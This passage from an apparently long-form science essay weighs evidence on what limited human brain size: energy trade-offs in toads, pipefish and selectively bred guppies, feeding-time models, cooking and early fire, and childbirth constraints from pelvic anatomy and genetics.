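Comparing members of a single species avoids most of the problem of ancestry but introduces another problem, because individuals that find more food can put more energy into every organ. Suppose one toad has 100 units of energy and uses 10 for its brain and 20 for its gut, while a better-fed toad has 150 and uses 18 and 27. The second toad uses a larger share of its energy for its brain and a smaller share for its gut, yet both organs are bigger.

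Something like this may have happened in *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The team dissected Minshan toads from three sites between 2,594 and 3,441 metres on the Tibetan Plateau, expecting the thin air and short summers to strengthen any trade-off. Toads with larger brains also had larger guts, livers, kidneys, lungs and testes. The only trade-off was between brain size and ovary size at the middle site, and it was barely significant.

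Tsuboi, Shoji and colleagues (2016), in *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, tried to get around the problem by comparing animals under different reproductive demands. They caught 20 female Pacific seaweed pipefish, 20 males carrying embryos in their brood pouches and 20 males without embryos in a Japanese bay during the breeding season. Brain size had no relation to gut size in any of the three groups. Females produce eggs continuously and had very little fat to spare, and those with larger brains had less fat around their organs (P = 0.008). Males showed no such pattern.

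This resembles the trade-off with fat in mammals, and it appeared where one would expect it, in the fish with the least energy to spare. But it is one of about 17 correlations between the brain and other tissues. If none of those correlations were real, roughly one study in eight would produce a result at least this strong by chance.

### Breeding guppies for brain size

A breeding experiment can separate brain size from luck with food, because the researchers decide which animals reproduce and keep them all in the same conditions. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues did this with guppies, small fish from Trinidad. A guppy's brain can only be weighed after its death, so the team let each pair breed first. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the steps:

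1. The team set up three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs.
2. After each pair had produced at least two clutches, they killed the parents, weighed their brains and calculated how far each brain was above or below the weight expected for the fish's length.
3. They added up the two parents' scores and bred from the offspring of the top and bottom quarters, which gave three large-brained and three small-brained lines.
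4. In later generations they bred from the offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs in each direction.

The lines separated quickly. Their brain size relative to body size differed by 9% after two generations (*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*) and by 13.6% in the fourth (*On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*). By the fifth, the gap was 15.4% and the number of neurons differed by 11.9% (*Brain size does not predict learning strategies*). Selection in the wild is rarely this strong, but the result shows how much inherited variation in brain size a population can hold.

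Guppies bred for larger brains had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring. *Being smart comes at a price* reports that the offspring were no smaller. Since the team selected only on brain size, and the difference held across three independent pairs of lines, this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation between species. The mechanism is less certain, because genes that enlarge the brain may affect the gut directly, whether or not energy is short. The team compared large-brained lines with small-brained ones, so part of the difference could also come from small-brained fish growing larger guts. Some traits increased along with the brain, as the title of the paper on sexual traits indicates.

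The team also tested whether the larger brains were useful. They trained females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols, then removed the food and recorded which card each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often (P = 0.006). Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that the fish might have differed in appetite or in a built-in preference for one of the cards. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that every fish had eaten during training and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant preference between the cards. Their evidence on appetite is weaker, because they found no difference in feeding but tested only 24 females.

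Later tests gave mixed results. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. But when the group gave 96 females a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict the strategies the fish used to learn it.

These experiments measured how a larger brain reduces fitness much better than how it increases fitness. The fish had regular meals and no predators in their tanks, so better learning had little chance to make up for the lost offspring. It might have done so in a river, where the best brain size could be larger or smaller than that of either set of lines.

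Aiello was wary of applying the result beyond guppies and, in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, asked for similar experiments on mammals such as mice. Mice would be a much better guide to hominins, because comparisons among mammals have not found the trade-off between brain and gut seen in guppies.

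## Cooking and feeding time: models, experiments and traces of fire

Hominins seem to have fuelled larger brains partly by eating more, and an animal can eat only what it has time to find and chew. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, argued that great apes have small brains for their size because the day is too short to feed both a large body and a large brain. They thought *Homo erectus* probably escaped this limit by cooking. Their calculation is simple, and working through it shows how easily the limit changes.

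### A limit set by hours of feeding

In the model, an animal needs energy for its body and its brain, and gets it by feeding. Lingam (2022), in *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes*, restates the three amounts, which in kcal a day are

body = 70 × M^0.75

brain = 6 × 10⁻⁹ × N

intake = 25.4 × H × M^0.526

Here M is body mass in kilograms, N is the number of neurons and H is the hours spent feeding per day. The first line is Kleiber's law, an approximate rule for the energy mammals use at rest. The second is Herculano-Houzel's fixed budget per neuron. The third comes from the body masses and feeding hours of ten primate species. Doubling an animal's mass raises its hourly energy intake by 44% but its body's needs by 68%, so larger animals have to feed for longer.

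An exponent near 0.5 makes sense for an animal that feeds as it walks. Lingam assumes that hourly intake depends on the animal's speed multiplied by its reach. Reach should grow with body length, or as M^(1/3), and earlier studies estimate that speed grows as between M^(1/6) and M^(1/4). Adding the exponents for reach and speed gives a total between 0.50 and 0.58.

An animal that keeps a steady weight takes in exactly what its body and brain use. Solving for the number of neurons gives

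N = (25.4 × H × M^0.526 − 70 × M^0.75) / (6 × 10⁻⁹)

The time a primate spends feeding each day limits how many neurons a body of a given size can support. Lingam assumes that an ape could sustain at most about eight hours of feeding a day. With eight hours, the maximum number of neurons peaks at about 50 billion in a body of about 25 kg. It then falls as the body grows, reaching zero at about 115 kg, where the body uses everything the animal eats. Above 25 kg, a primate would have to feed for longer to have both a heavier body and more neurons.

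A 70 kg human with 86 billion neurons would need 1,694 kcal a day for the body and 516 for the brain, or 2,210 in all. The formula gives an animal of that mass 237 kcal for each hour of feeding, so

H = 2,210 / 237 = 9.3 hours

In eight hours the same person would take in about 1,900 kcal. That leaves only 200 for the brain, enough for 34 billion neurons.

The same formula can be applied to a gorilla and to *Homo erectus*, using published estimates of their neuron numbers.

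| | Body mass (kg) | Neurons (billions) | Body (kcal a day) | Brain (kcal a day) | Intake (kcal an hour) | Hours of feeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 110 | 33 | 2,378 | 198 | 301 | 8.6 |
| *Homo erectus* | 58 | 62 | 1,471 | 372 | 215 | 8.6 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 70 | 86 | 1,694 | 516 | 237 | 9.3 |

By this formula, a gorilla feeds for more than eight hours a day, so eight hours can't be a firm maximum. A human feeding under the same conditions would need only about 45 minutes more.

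The energy left for the brain is also a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in intake has a large effect. A person could support all 86 billion neurons with eight hours of feeding by getting 276 kcal an hour, 17% more than the formula allows. As an illustration, Lingam reached almost the same number of neurons by making the body 1.3 °C warmer, on the assumption that warmth speeds up feeding more than it does the body's use of energy.

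### How much food an hour of foraging brings in

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, objected to the formula for intake. The ten primates behind it eat mostly fruit and other plants, while hominins also ate meat and seeds. The team therefore dropped the link between hourly intake and body mass and treated the return from an hour's foraging, Q, as a number that could take any plausible value. They also raised the body's needs to allow for moderate activity. With r for the brain's share of body mass, their equation is

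H × Q = 103 × ((1 − r) × M)^0.75 + 6 × 10⁻⁹ × N

They concluded that early hominins could have supported a large brain on raw food by foraging for five or six hours a day. For a modern human who obtains 500 kcal an hour, the equation gives 5.9 hours.

The two papers differ in both the energy needed and the energy gained per hour. Changing one at a time shows which matters. The original hourly intake was calculated from the primates' energy needs, so if those animals were more active than the 2012 paper assumed, they must also have been finding proportionally more food. The third row below allows for this.

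| Energy needed by a 70 kg human (kcal a day) | Intake (kcal an hour) | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,210 (2012 paper) | 237 (2012 paper) | 9.3 |
| 2,971 (2016 paper) | 237 | 12.5 |
| 2,971 | 349 (237 scaled up for activity) | 8.5 |
| 2,210 | 500 (2016 paper) | 4.4 |
| 2,971 | 500 | 5.9 |

The disagreement is almost entirely about whether a hominin could gather 500 kcal an hour. Any rule that gave a 70 kg animal 237 kcal an hour would produce the same 9.3 hours of feeding, whether or not intake depends on body mass.

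Body mass does matter when comparing animals of different sizes. Cornélio and colleagues calculate that a 110 kg gorilla could shrink to 100 kg and use the energy saved to increase its neurons from 33 billion to 60 billion. They take this as evidence against a serious trade-off between body and brain, but they assume the smaller gorilla would find just as much food. Under the 2012 formula it would find less, and the same hours of feeding would support only about 39 billion neurons.

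The evidence for 500 kcal an hour comes from recent hunter-gatherers. Cornélio and colleagues cite figures for the Hadza and the Bushmen of the Kalahari, who forage for three to five hours a day and bring back 2,140 to 3,000 kcal, or roughly 430 to 1,000 an hour. These people hunt with bows, dig with sticks and cook their food, so their returns are weak evidence of what hominins with little such technique could gather two million years ago. The foraging hours also exclude some of the time spent preparing and eating food, which the 2012 model counts as feeding time for apes.

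The 2012 calculation is decent evidence that a primate with a human brain could not easily live as a gorilla does, but it doesn't show that cooking solved the problem. National Geographic pointed out when the paper appeared that eating more animal protein and fat might have been enough.

### Cooked, pounded and sliced food

The primatologist Richard Wrangham, who has made the fullest case for cooking, proposes that *Homo erectus* evolved its larger brain because it cooked. Heat softens food, makes starch easier to digest and unfolds proteins, so a mouthful takes less chewing and yields more energy. The anatomical evidence is indirect. *Burn Selection*, a review of how fire affected human evolution, lists smaller jaws and a shorter gut alongside the larger brain as possible signs of cooking by about 1.7 million years ago. *First Bites*, a review of infant feeding, gives the time people spend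 eating as about an hour a day, compared with 12 hours if they ate a raw diet like that of other primates.

Carmody, Weintraub and Wrangham tested the energy claim on mice in 2011. They fed the mice beef or sweet potato, either raw or cooked and either whole or pounded, and tracked their weight. The mice got more energy from cooked food, and cooking helped more than pounding did.

Cornélio and colleagues repeated the comparison of raw and cooked meat and got a different result. They gave adult male mice cubes of lean beef for four days, either raw or roasted for 15 minutes at 220 °C, and weighed the mice and their leftovers daily. Both groups lost about 2 grams on the first day and then held steady. The mice on cooked beef ate more and needed more meat for the same change in weight, perhaps because roasting melted away some of the fat.

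This is a fair but limited challenge to the claim about meat. Four days is a short time to detect a difference in energy from body weight, especially when every animal first lost 4 to 6% of its weight because the diet was unfamiliar. The team also did not test tubers, which matter more to Wrangham's case because raw starch is hard to digest. They accept that more experiments are needed and note that Carmody and Wrangham themselves described the earlier studies as few and often contradictory.

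Cutting and pounding food needs no fire, and hominins were eating meat and using stone tools more than two million years ago. Zink and Lieberman (2016) measured how often and how forcefully people chewed meat and starchy tubers prepared in different ways. They estimated that replacing a third of a tuber diet with meat would cut the number of chews by 13% and the total chewing force by 15%. Slicing the meat and pounding the tubers would cut chews by another 5% and force by another 12%.

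If feeding time fell in proportion to chewing, a cut in chewing of about 18% would raise the energy gained per hour by about a fifth, slightly more than the 17% that the feeding-time model requires to support a human brain on eight hours of feeding a day. The real gain would be smaller, because feeding time also includes searching and picking, and pounding takes time too. But this calculation also leaves out the fact that meat is richer in energy than most wild plants. Stone tools and meat could plausibly have made the first expansion of *Homo* possible without fire.

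### Using fire and making fire

Hominins could have used fire long before they could make it. The simplest use is to forage over burnt ground. A group might also carry a burning branch home from a wildfire and keep the fire going for a while. People who can make fire, by striking sparks or rubbing wood until something catches, don't have to wait for lightning. The difference matters for the feeding-time model because cooked food saves time every day only if there is a fire nearly every day.

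| Site | Approximate age (years ago) | Traces | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koobi Fora and Chesowanja, Kenya | 1.5–1.4 million | Burnt sediment, heated stones and lumps of baked clay in the open | Use, or a wildfire |
| Wonderwerk Cave, South Africa (lower layer) | 1.79–1.07 million | Burnt bones of small animals deep in the cave | Occasional use, disputed |
| Wonderwerk Cave (upper layer) | 1 million | Ash, burnt bones and heated stone tools | Use |
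| Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, Israel | 790,000 | Repeated burning in the same places, with burnt nuts | Controlled use |
| Barnham, England | just over 400,000 | Heated clay and handaxes, with iron pyrite | Making |
| Qesem Cave, Israel | 380,000–200,000 | Hearths with burnt bones and tools | Regular use, including cooking |

Open-air sites are the hardest to interpret. *The discovery of fire by humans* describes the clay at Chesowanja as lying among stone tools and animal remains, but a natural fire nearby could still have burnt it. Traces of fire deep inside caves are better evidence because wildfires do not reach that far in.

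*New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reports the oldest evidence of fire use in a cave. The team examined small animal bones from barn owl pellets found about 30 metres inside the cave. They used infrared spectroscopy to detect a change in bone mineral that occurs above about 537 °C. In a second test, they viewed the bones under blue light through a red filter, which makes burnt bone appear to glow. Both tests identified all 32 white and grey bones from the lower layer as burnt. The team thinks that *Homo erectus* carried fire in from the landscape and that it ignited the pellets covering the cave floor. They found no evidence of cooking.

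Few archaeologists doubt that the bones burned, but it is less certain that hominins were responsible. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Hominids used fire more than 700,000 years earlier than previously estimated*, the prehistorian Juan Manuel Jiménez Arenas notes that nothing directly ties hominins to the flames. He would have liked the team to burn some pellets to see how long they last and whether the smoke makes a cave unbearable. Joaquín Panera questions the date, since the lower layer could be anywhere from 1.79 to 1.07 million years old. Michael Chazan, one of the paper's authors, told Archaeology Magazine in *Traces of Homo erectus Fire Use Dated to 1.8 Million Years Ago* that he was comfortable with 1.7 to 1.8 million years, but that fire use at the time was only occasional.

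The best early evidence for making fire is much younger, at about 400,000 years old. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch of reddened clay the size of a small campfire, four broken handaxes with heat damage, and two pieces of iron pyrite, all from an old clay pit at Barnham in Suffolk. Pyrite gives off sparks when struck against flint, and it is very rare in the area, so someone probably brought it there to make fire. Some of the sediment had been hotter than 750 °C, according to Refractor's *Neanderthals were actually making fire 400,000 years ago*, and the patch had burned repeatedly. The next oldest evidence of making fire, from northern France, is only about 50,000 years old.

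Before Barnham, the case for early fire-making depended largely on scratches on stone tools. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* found wear on Neanderthal handaxes that resembled the marks left by striking pyrite. *Use it or lose it* criticised that study for finding no pyrite on the tools and for not making the comparison marks blind. The pyrite found at Barnham addresses the first criticism, but only at that site. It doesn't show that every group knew the technique, or that those who did never lost it. But pyrite crumbles in damp air, so archaeologists should expect to find very little of it even if people made fire often.

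### Did brains grow when people began to cook?

Cornélio and colleagues plotted the largest brain volume known for each hominin species against the species' earliest date. A straight line fitted the points well (R² = 0.80), with no jump when fire appeared. Some *Homo erectus* brains had already reached about 1,030 cm³ by 1.5 million years ago, but the team found no strong evidence of controlled fire before 790,000 years ago.

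This is a serious problem for the cooking hypothesis as an explanation of the first expansion of *Homo*, which Gingerich dates to between about 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago. Wonderwerk reduces the problem only a little, because even on Chazan's dating, a fire that somebody occasionally carried into a cave would not have provided a whole species with daily cooked meals.

The second expansion, which began about 700,000 years ago, fits the cooking hypothesis better. By then hominins at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov were repeatedly burning things in the same spots. A straight line drawn through the whole record could easily hide a contribution from cooking in this period. But the start of the expansion is poorly dated, and cooking was not the only thing that changed. Fire-making at Barnham came later still, when European hominins already had brains of around 1,200 cm³.

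The absence of visible traces of fire is also weak evidence that a site had no fire. Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, detected burning at an Israeli site that had no visible trace of it. More of the old sites may turn out to have had fires. For now, though, the evidence favours better food and stone tools as the explanation for the first expansion of the brain, while cooking may have helped in the second.

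### A limit that technique can move

Feeding time is a poor explanation for why brains stopped growing. Whether they stopped 100,000 or 10,000 years ago, people already had fire, cooked food and effective hunting. On the model's figures, a brain with 10% more neurons would use another 52 kcal a day, which would take 13 minutes of feeding at the ape rate or 6 minutes at 500 kcal an hour. Recent hunter-gatherers foraged for three to five hours a day and could have found the extra time.

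Hunger could still have limited brain size even if people had hours to spare. During a drought, another hour of searching can yield almost no food, however good the tools. People may also have used the extra food they gained to raise more children instead of larger-brained ones.

Another weakness of the model as an explanation for a limit on brain size is that food intake depends on body mass and feeding time but not on the number of neurons, so a better brain doesn't help a hominin find more food. Yet an increase of only 2.3% in the food gained per hour would support 10% more neurons without increasing daily feeding time.

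## Childbirth: pelvis measurements, walking experiments and genetics

Tools and cooking can provide more food for a larger brain, but before surgery, a baby could not be born if its head was too large for its mother's pelvis. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed that upright walking had reshaped the pelvis and shrunk the birth canal, and that brains had then grown, creating a conflict he called the obstetrical dilemma. If he was right, childbirth could have stopped human brains from evolving to be larger, because each further increase would have killed more mothers and babies.

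*The obstetrical dilemma hypothesis* (Haeusler, Grunstra and colleagues, 2021) separates several claims that the name now covers. One is that natural selection favours a larger pelvis in some ways and a smaller one in others. Another is that walking on two legs is the reason it favours a smaller one. Washburn also thought that babies are born early, and therefore helpless, so that their heads still fit. Later writers added that women's pelves differ from men's because only women give birth. All of these claims assume that human heads fit the birth canal unusually tightly. Some of them could be true and others false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

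### Deaths in childbirth without surgery

Death rates among hunter-gatherers with little access to doctors give a rough idea of how dangerous birth used to be. Haeusler and colleagues report about 670 maternal deaths per 100,000 births among the Aché of Paraguay, 1,020 among the Hadza, 1,300 to 1,800 among the Hiwi of Venezuela and 3,520 among the Agta of the Philippines. The worldwide figure for 2020 was 223, according to *Humans are not unique* (Grunstra, 2026).

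Bleeding and infection kill more mothers than stuck heads do, so most of these women died of other causes. Haeusler and colleagues attribute 8 to 17% of maternal deaths directly to obstructed labour, in which the baby stops moving down the canal despite strong contractions. A mismatch between head and pelvis causes about 65% of obstructed labours. If those shares applied to the Hadza, one mother died from a mismatch in every 900 to 1,900 births. A woman who gave birth six times would have had a 0.3 to 0.7% risk of dying this way.

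This figure is rough, because the shares come from other populations, some of them malnourished. It probably understates selection against large heads, because a baby can die when its mother survives, and some fatal bleeding and infection begins with an obstructed labour. The danger is also old, since the earliest known skeletons of women with a fetus still in the pelvis date from 37,000 to 10,000 years ago. By Gingerich's dates, brains were still growing then.

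### How tightly the head fits

The birth canal begins at the pelvic inlet, a ring formed by the pubic bones in front, the hip bones at the sides and the sacrum (the fused base of the spine) at the back. It then passes through a middle section and ends at the outlet. Textbooks usually illustrate how tightly a newborn's head fits the inlet with a diagram based on measurements that the primatologist Adolph Schultz made in the 1940s. In the diagram, a filled oval represents the head and an open oval around it represents the inlet. The human head almost fills the inlet, while great ape heads have plenty of room.

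Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, found two faults in Schultz's diagram. He measured the inlet from the top of the pubic joint to the top of the sacrum. The head must pass through that gap in humans, but in other primates the sacrum sits higher, so the line slants upwards and makes the inlet look longer than the space the head must pass through. He also drew every head as if the baby arrived brow and crown together. Human babies usually tuck in their chins, so the back of the head comes first, and many monkeys are born face first. Both positions present a smaller area to the canal than the one he drew.

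The team scanned the pelves of 130 adult females from 29 species. For each species they found the point on the sacrum that actually closes off the inlet, flattened the ring onto a plane, and had a computer search for the largest ellipse that would fit inside. They modelled the newborn's head as an ellipse too, from its breadth and its height in the usual birth position. The cephalopelvic proportion is the area of the head divided by the area available in the inlet. Since both shapes are ellipses, it comes to

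(head breadth × head height) / (inlet length × inlet width)

where length and width are the axes of the inlet's ellipse. At 1, the two areas are equal.

The new measurements of the pelvic inlet were 11% smaller on average than the old ones in the other primates, and the new measurements of head area were 23.6% smaller. The ratio of the newborn's head area to the inlet area is 0.82 in humans, the tightest fit among the apes, and 0.37 in chimpanzees. In squirrel monkeys it is 1.92, so the head has nearly twice the area of the inlet.

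Body size explains part of the pattern. Small primates have large babies for their size and also small inlets. The line that the team fitted across species is roughly

expected proportion = 5.6 × M^−0.247

where M is the mother's weight in grams. Doubling her weight lowers the expected proportion by about 16%. The weights below are round figures chosen for illustration.

| Species | Mother's weight (kg) | Measured proportion | Expected at that weight |
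|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 0.7 | 1.92 | 1.11 |
| Cotton-top tamarin | 0.4 | 1.87 | 1.28 |
| Human | 60 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Chimpanzee | 40 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Torres-Tamayo and colleagues conclude that humans are neither unique nor unusual in having a tight fit between the newborn's head and the mother's pelvis. They are right that humans are not unique, but the human fit is more than twice as tight as their own trend line predicts for a primate that large. They trace this to a large newborn head and a small pelvic inlet, the combination Washburn had in mind.

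How tightly a newborn's head fits the mother's pelvis does not reliably predict how dangerous the birth will be. In squirrel monkeys, the hip bones separate during labour and roughly double the area of the inlet, which would reduce the ratio of head size to inlet size from 1.92 to about 0.96. In baboons the inlet grows by about 30%, while human ligaments stretch comparatively little. Despite this widening, squirrel monkeys often have difficult births, and 16% of infants in one captive colony were stillborn. Japanese macaques also have a fairly tight fit, but researchers who followed one population for 27 years recorded no maternal deaths from childbirth.

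### Why two teams disagree about chimpanzees

Two years earlier, Webb, Fornai and colleagues (2024) had reached almost the opposite conclusion about chimpanzees. In *Gradual exacerbation of obstetric constraints during hominoid evolution*, they simulated chimpanzee births in three dimensions and found the middle of the birth canal about as constricted as in humans, and the outlet even narrower.

Torres-Tamayo's team measured at the inlet, while Webb's measured lower down, near the end of the sacrum, where the distance from sacrum to pubis is smaller. The teams also measured different quantities. Webb's team centred the head in the canal and took the smallest distance between skull and bone. If a round head 7 cm across passes through an oval opening 8 cm by 14 cm, it fills only 44% of the area, so the fit looks roomy. But across the 8 cm width the head has only half a centimetre to spare on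 each side, so the fit looks tight by Webb's measure.

The pelvic bones also move during birth, which adds uncertainty. In human labour the sacrum tilts and adds 1 to 2 cm to an outlet of about 10 cm. Nobody knows how far it tilts in chimpanzees, which is one reason Torres-Tamayo and colleagues studied only the more rigid inlet. Observing births would resolve more than either model can, but Nicole Webb told the University of Zurich that people very rarely see great apes give birth in the wild.

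The dispute bears on whether birth became difficult before the human brain grew large. Webb and colleagues think that birth became harder in stages, first as apes grew larger and the joint at the front of the pelvis stiffened, then as upright walking shortened the hip bones. If so, human ancestors had a constricted birth canal long before they had large brains. But if chimpanzees have room to spare during birth, more of the human difficulty arose after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

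Webb's team also found that female chimpanzees have larger pelvic canals than males, although their bodies are smaller. Because chimpanzee newborns have much smaller heads than human newborns, this weakens the idea that women's pelves became roomier than men's only because human babies had large brains.

### Difficult birth in other mammals

Obstructed births would be rare in wild animals if natural selection could easily remove them. To see whether they are, Grunstra collected records of difficult birth from veterinarians, zoos, farms and field biologists. Difficult births occur in 16 of the 19 orders of placental mammals, and biologists have seen them in the wild in eight of those orders. Rates in the wild reach about 3% of births and are probably underestimates, because observers tend to notice only the worst cases.

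Some species seem to fare about as badly in giving birth as humans without medicine. In a wild colony of northern fur seals, difficult birth caused 16% of adult female deaths during the breeding season. In pronghorns, a North American relative of antelopes and deer, oversized or badly positioned fetuses caused 7 to 13%. Nearly one in ten wild spotted hyenas dies giving birth for the first time. Among the Agta, Hiwi and Hadza, childbirth causes 10 to 15% of women's deaths. The human figures include other complications of pregnancy and birth, so the comparison makes humans look somewhat worse than they are.

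None of these animals walks on two legs or has a brain like a human's, but they tend to have large, well-developed young. A large newborn keeps warm more easily and is more likely to survive, so selection increases newborn size until some births fail. The size of the whole baby therefore matters as well as its brain. Human newborns are about twice as heavy as those of great apes, and some of the danger of childbirth would remain even if their brains were smaller.

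Grunstra's comparison does not show that human childbirth is easy, or that upright walking played no part in making it hard. Species can have similar death rates for different reasons. In the hyena, for example, the main obstacle is soft tissue, because the pups must pass through a long, narrow clitoris.

### Do wider hips make walking harder?

The idea that hips must stay narrow comes from a simple lever. When a walker stands on one leg, the pelvis would drop on the unsupported side if muscles on the outside of the hip, the abductors, did not hold it level. *Variability and the form–function framework in evolutionary biomechanics and human locomotion* describes the usual calculation. It takes the body's weight to act through the middle of the pelvis, at a distance from the hip joint equal to half the distance between the two joints. With W for the weight, b for that distance and a for the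 distance from the joint to the abductors' line of pull, the muscles need a force of

F = W × b / a

If hips become 20% wider and a stays the same, the muscles have to pull 20% harder, which should use more energy.

Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015), in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*, tested living people and found that those with wider pelvises did not use more energy to walk. The lever calculation assumes a person balancing motionless, but a real walker can shift posture and share the work among muscles. Gildee and Kramer (2026), in *Testing the limits*, caution that measurements of living people could miss an evolutionary limit, because it may show up only in bodies outside the range that people have now.

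In *Did energy costs of walking limit the evolution of a larger human birth canal?*, Stansfield and colleagues (2026) used a computer model of the muscles and skeleton to predict how bodies with proportions beyond the modern range would walk. Changing hip width by 20% changed the abductors' energy use by about 10%, as expected from the lever, but changed the whole body's by only about 1%, because other muscles' energy use shifted the other way. Leg length had 2.5 times as much effect.

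If someone uses 400 kcal a day on walking, hips 20% wider would add 4 kcal, far less than the extra 30 kcal a day that a 10% larger brain would use. The total energy used in walking is therefore a poor explanation for why hips stayed narrow. Stansfield and colleagues suggest that if walking did restrict the pelvis, it did so through particular muscles, which might tire sooner with wider hips. Tired hips could matter to someone carrying a child all day, though a simulation of energy use doesn't show how much.

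These tests all concern width, which became central to the hypothesis only in the 1990s. Washburn had written about the distance from front to back. Upright walking shortened the upper part of the hip bone and brought the sacrum closer to the hip joints. Haeusler and colleagues found that, relative to the size of the hip joint, the pelvic inlet in women is 93% as wide as in female chimpanzees but only 61% as long from front to back. The 61% figure probably exaggerates the change, since it relies on the same slanting line that misled Schultz, but the difference in proportions is still large.

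Experiments on hip width don't contradict this part of Washburn's argument. Hip bones had already shortened in australopiths, whose brains were not much larger than a chimpanzee's, so upright posture can help explain why the human birth canal was short from front to back when brains began to grow. But if wider hips added so little to the energy used in walking, upright posture doesn't explain why the canal didn't widen afterwards.

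### The pelvic floor

The pelvic floor, the muscles and connective tissue that close the bottom of the pelvis, may also limit the size of the birth canal. In an upright animal it has to hold up the organs above it and also stretch enough to let a baby through. A wider opening leaves a larger area to support, so the floor is more likely to fail. This can lead to incontinence or prolapse, in which organs slip down into or out of the vagina. Barbara Fischer and Katya Stansfield argue for this explanation. KLI's *New Publication* (2026), from the research institute where both work, describes their evidence from other species, patients and mechanical models.

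The mechanism would act mainly on the lower part of the birth canal. *Reconsidering the developmental origins of adult disease paradigm* links the shape of the canal's inlet to upright posture and the shape of its outlet to pelvic floor support. A larger inlet would help less if the outlet stayed just as narrow.

In August 2026, Christoph Zollikofer, Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues published computer reconstructions of two Neanderthal pelves. One belonged to a young woman from Sima de las Palomas in Spain, the other to an 18-month-old child from Dederiyeh Cave in Syria. Popular Archaeology's *Pelvis morphology of Neanderthals and modern humans* (2026) reports that the parts involved in birth resembled those of modern people, but the angle of the hip joints and the leverage of the muscles differed. Neanderthals probably stood and walked somewhat differently from modern people. The University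 of Tokyo's *Rethinking Birth and Bipedalism* (2026) reports that the differences were present in infancy, before children begin to walk, so walking did not produce them.

The team infers that walking was not the main limit on the birth canal, because the outside of the pelvis could change while the canal stayed much the same. They suggest that pelvic-floor support was the more likely limit. The inference is somewhat persuasive, but it rests on very few skeletons, and pelvic floors do not fossilise. Both kinds of human also walked upright and had large-brained babies. Two slightly different ways of walking could have favoured equally narrow canals.

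### Evidence from 31,115 scans

Xu, Kun and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form*, looked for the trade-offs in living people. They trained a program to measure pelves in 31,115 low-dose X-ray scans from UK Biobank, a store of health and genetic data from British volunteers. They took seven measurements, including three of the birth canal. They then searched the volunteers' DNA for variants more common in people with a particular pelvic shape, and found them at 180 places in the genome.

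Genetic differences explained between 32 and 48% of the variation in these measurements, so natural selection has had plenty of inherited variation to act on. The team also compared the measurements with medical records and other traits.

| Trait or outcome | Link with a larger birth canal |
|---|---|
| Obstructed labour and emergency caesarean | Lower risk |
| Prolapse and incontinence | Higher risk |
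| Walking pace | Slower |
| Osteoarthritis of the hip | Higher risk |
| Back pain | Lower risk |

The first two rows are as expected if a wide canal helps in childbirth and a narrow one helps the pelvic floor. The labour result held for births that stalled because the cervix did not open far enough, but not for those in which the baby was badly positioned. This makes sense, since a wider pelvis would do little to turn a baby.

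The walking result is harder to interpret. People with wider canals walked more slowly, which seems to conflict with the experiments, but someone can walk slowly because of sore hips, or because they are in no hurry, without using more energy per kilometre. The associations with back pain and arthritis were also in opposite directions. All the participants had modern food and medicine, so the associations may not match those in the Ice Age. Prolapse in later life would also have reduced a woman's number of descendants less than a death in labour.

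The team used the same data to test Washburn's claim about early birth. If a short pregnancy were a way of getting the head out in time, genes for a narrow canal might go along with genes for earlier delivery. Xu and colleagues found no link between pelvic proportions and the length of pregnancy. A weakness of this test is that selection could have shortened pregnancy in the whole species long ago and left no such link among women today. But human pregnancy isn't short compared with that of other apes, which makes the claim doubtful in any case. (Some researchers think that birth comes when the mother can no longer meet the fetus's energy needs.)

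Researchers found that genes for a wider birth canal in mothers tend to go along with genes for a wider head, in both infants and adults. A daughter who inherits a large head from her mother would therefore tend to inherit a wider canal too. If this was also true in the past, selection for larger brains would have widened the canal to some degree, and childbirth would have limited brain size less than is usually thought. The correlation does not prove that head and canal width evolved together, because genetic correlations can also arise when people choose partners similar to themselves.

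### Why some births still fail

Obstructed labour kills mothers and babies, yet selection has not made heads small enough or birth canals large enough to eliminate it. Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2016, the cliff-edge model, which Grunstra extends to other mammals. A baby's chance of survival rises with its size, and the mother benefits from a narrow pelvis. Fitness therefore rises as the fit gets tighter, up to the "cliff edge" where the head no longer passes and fitness drops sharply.

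A simplified version with invented numbers shows what follows. Let z be the size of the newborn minus the size of the canal, measured in standard deviations, so that z = 0 is the tightest possible fit. Fitness is

w(z) = 1 + bz when z is 0 or less

w(z) = 0 when z is more than 0

Here b is the fitness gained when the fit gets tighter by one standard deviation. In a real population z varies along a bell curve, and selection can shift the average but cannot easily remove the spread. Average fitness is highest where

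h = b × s

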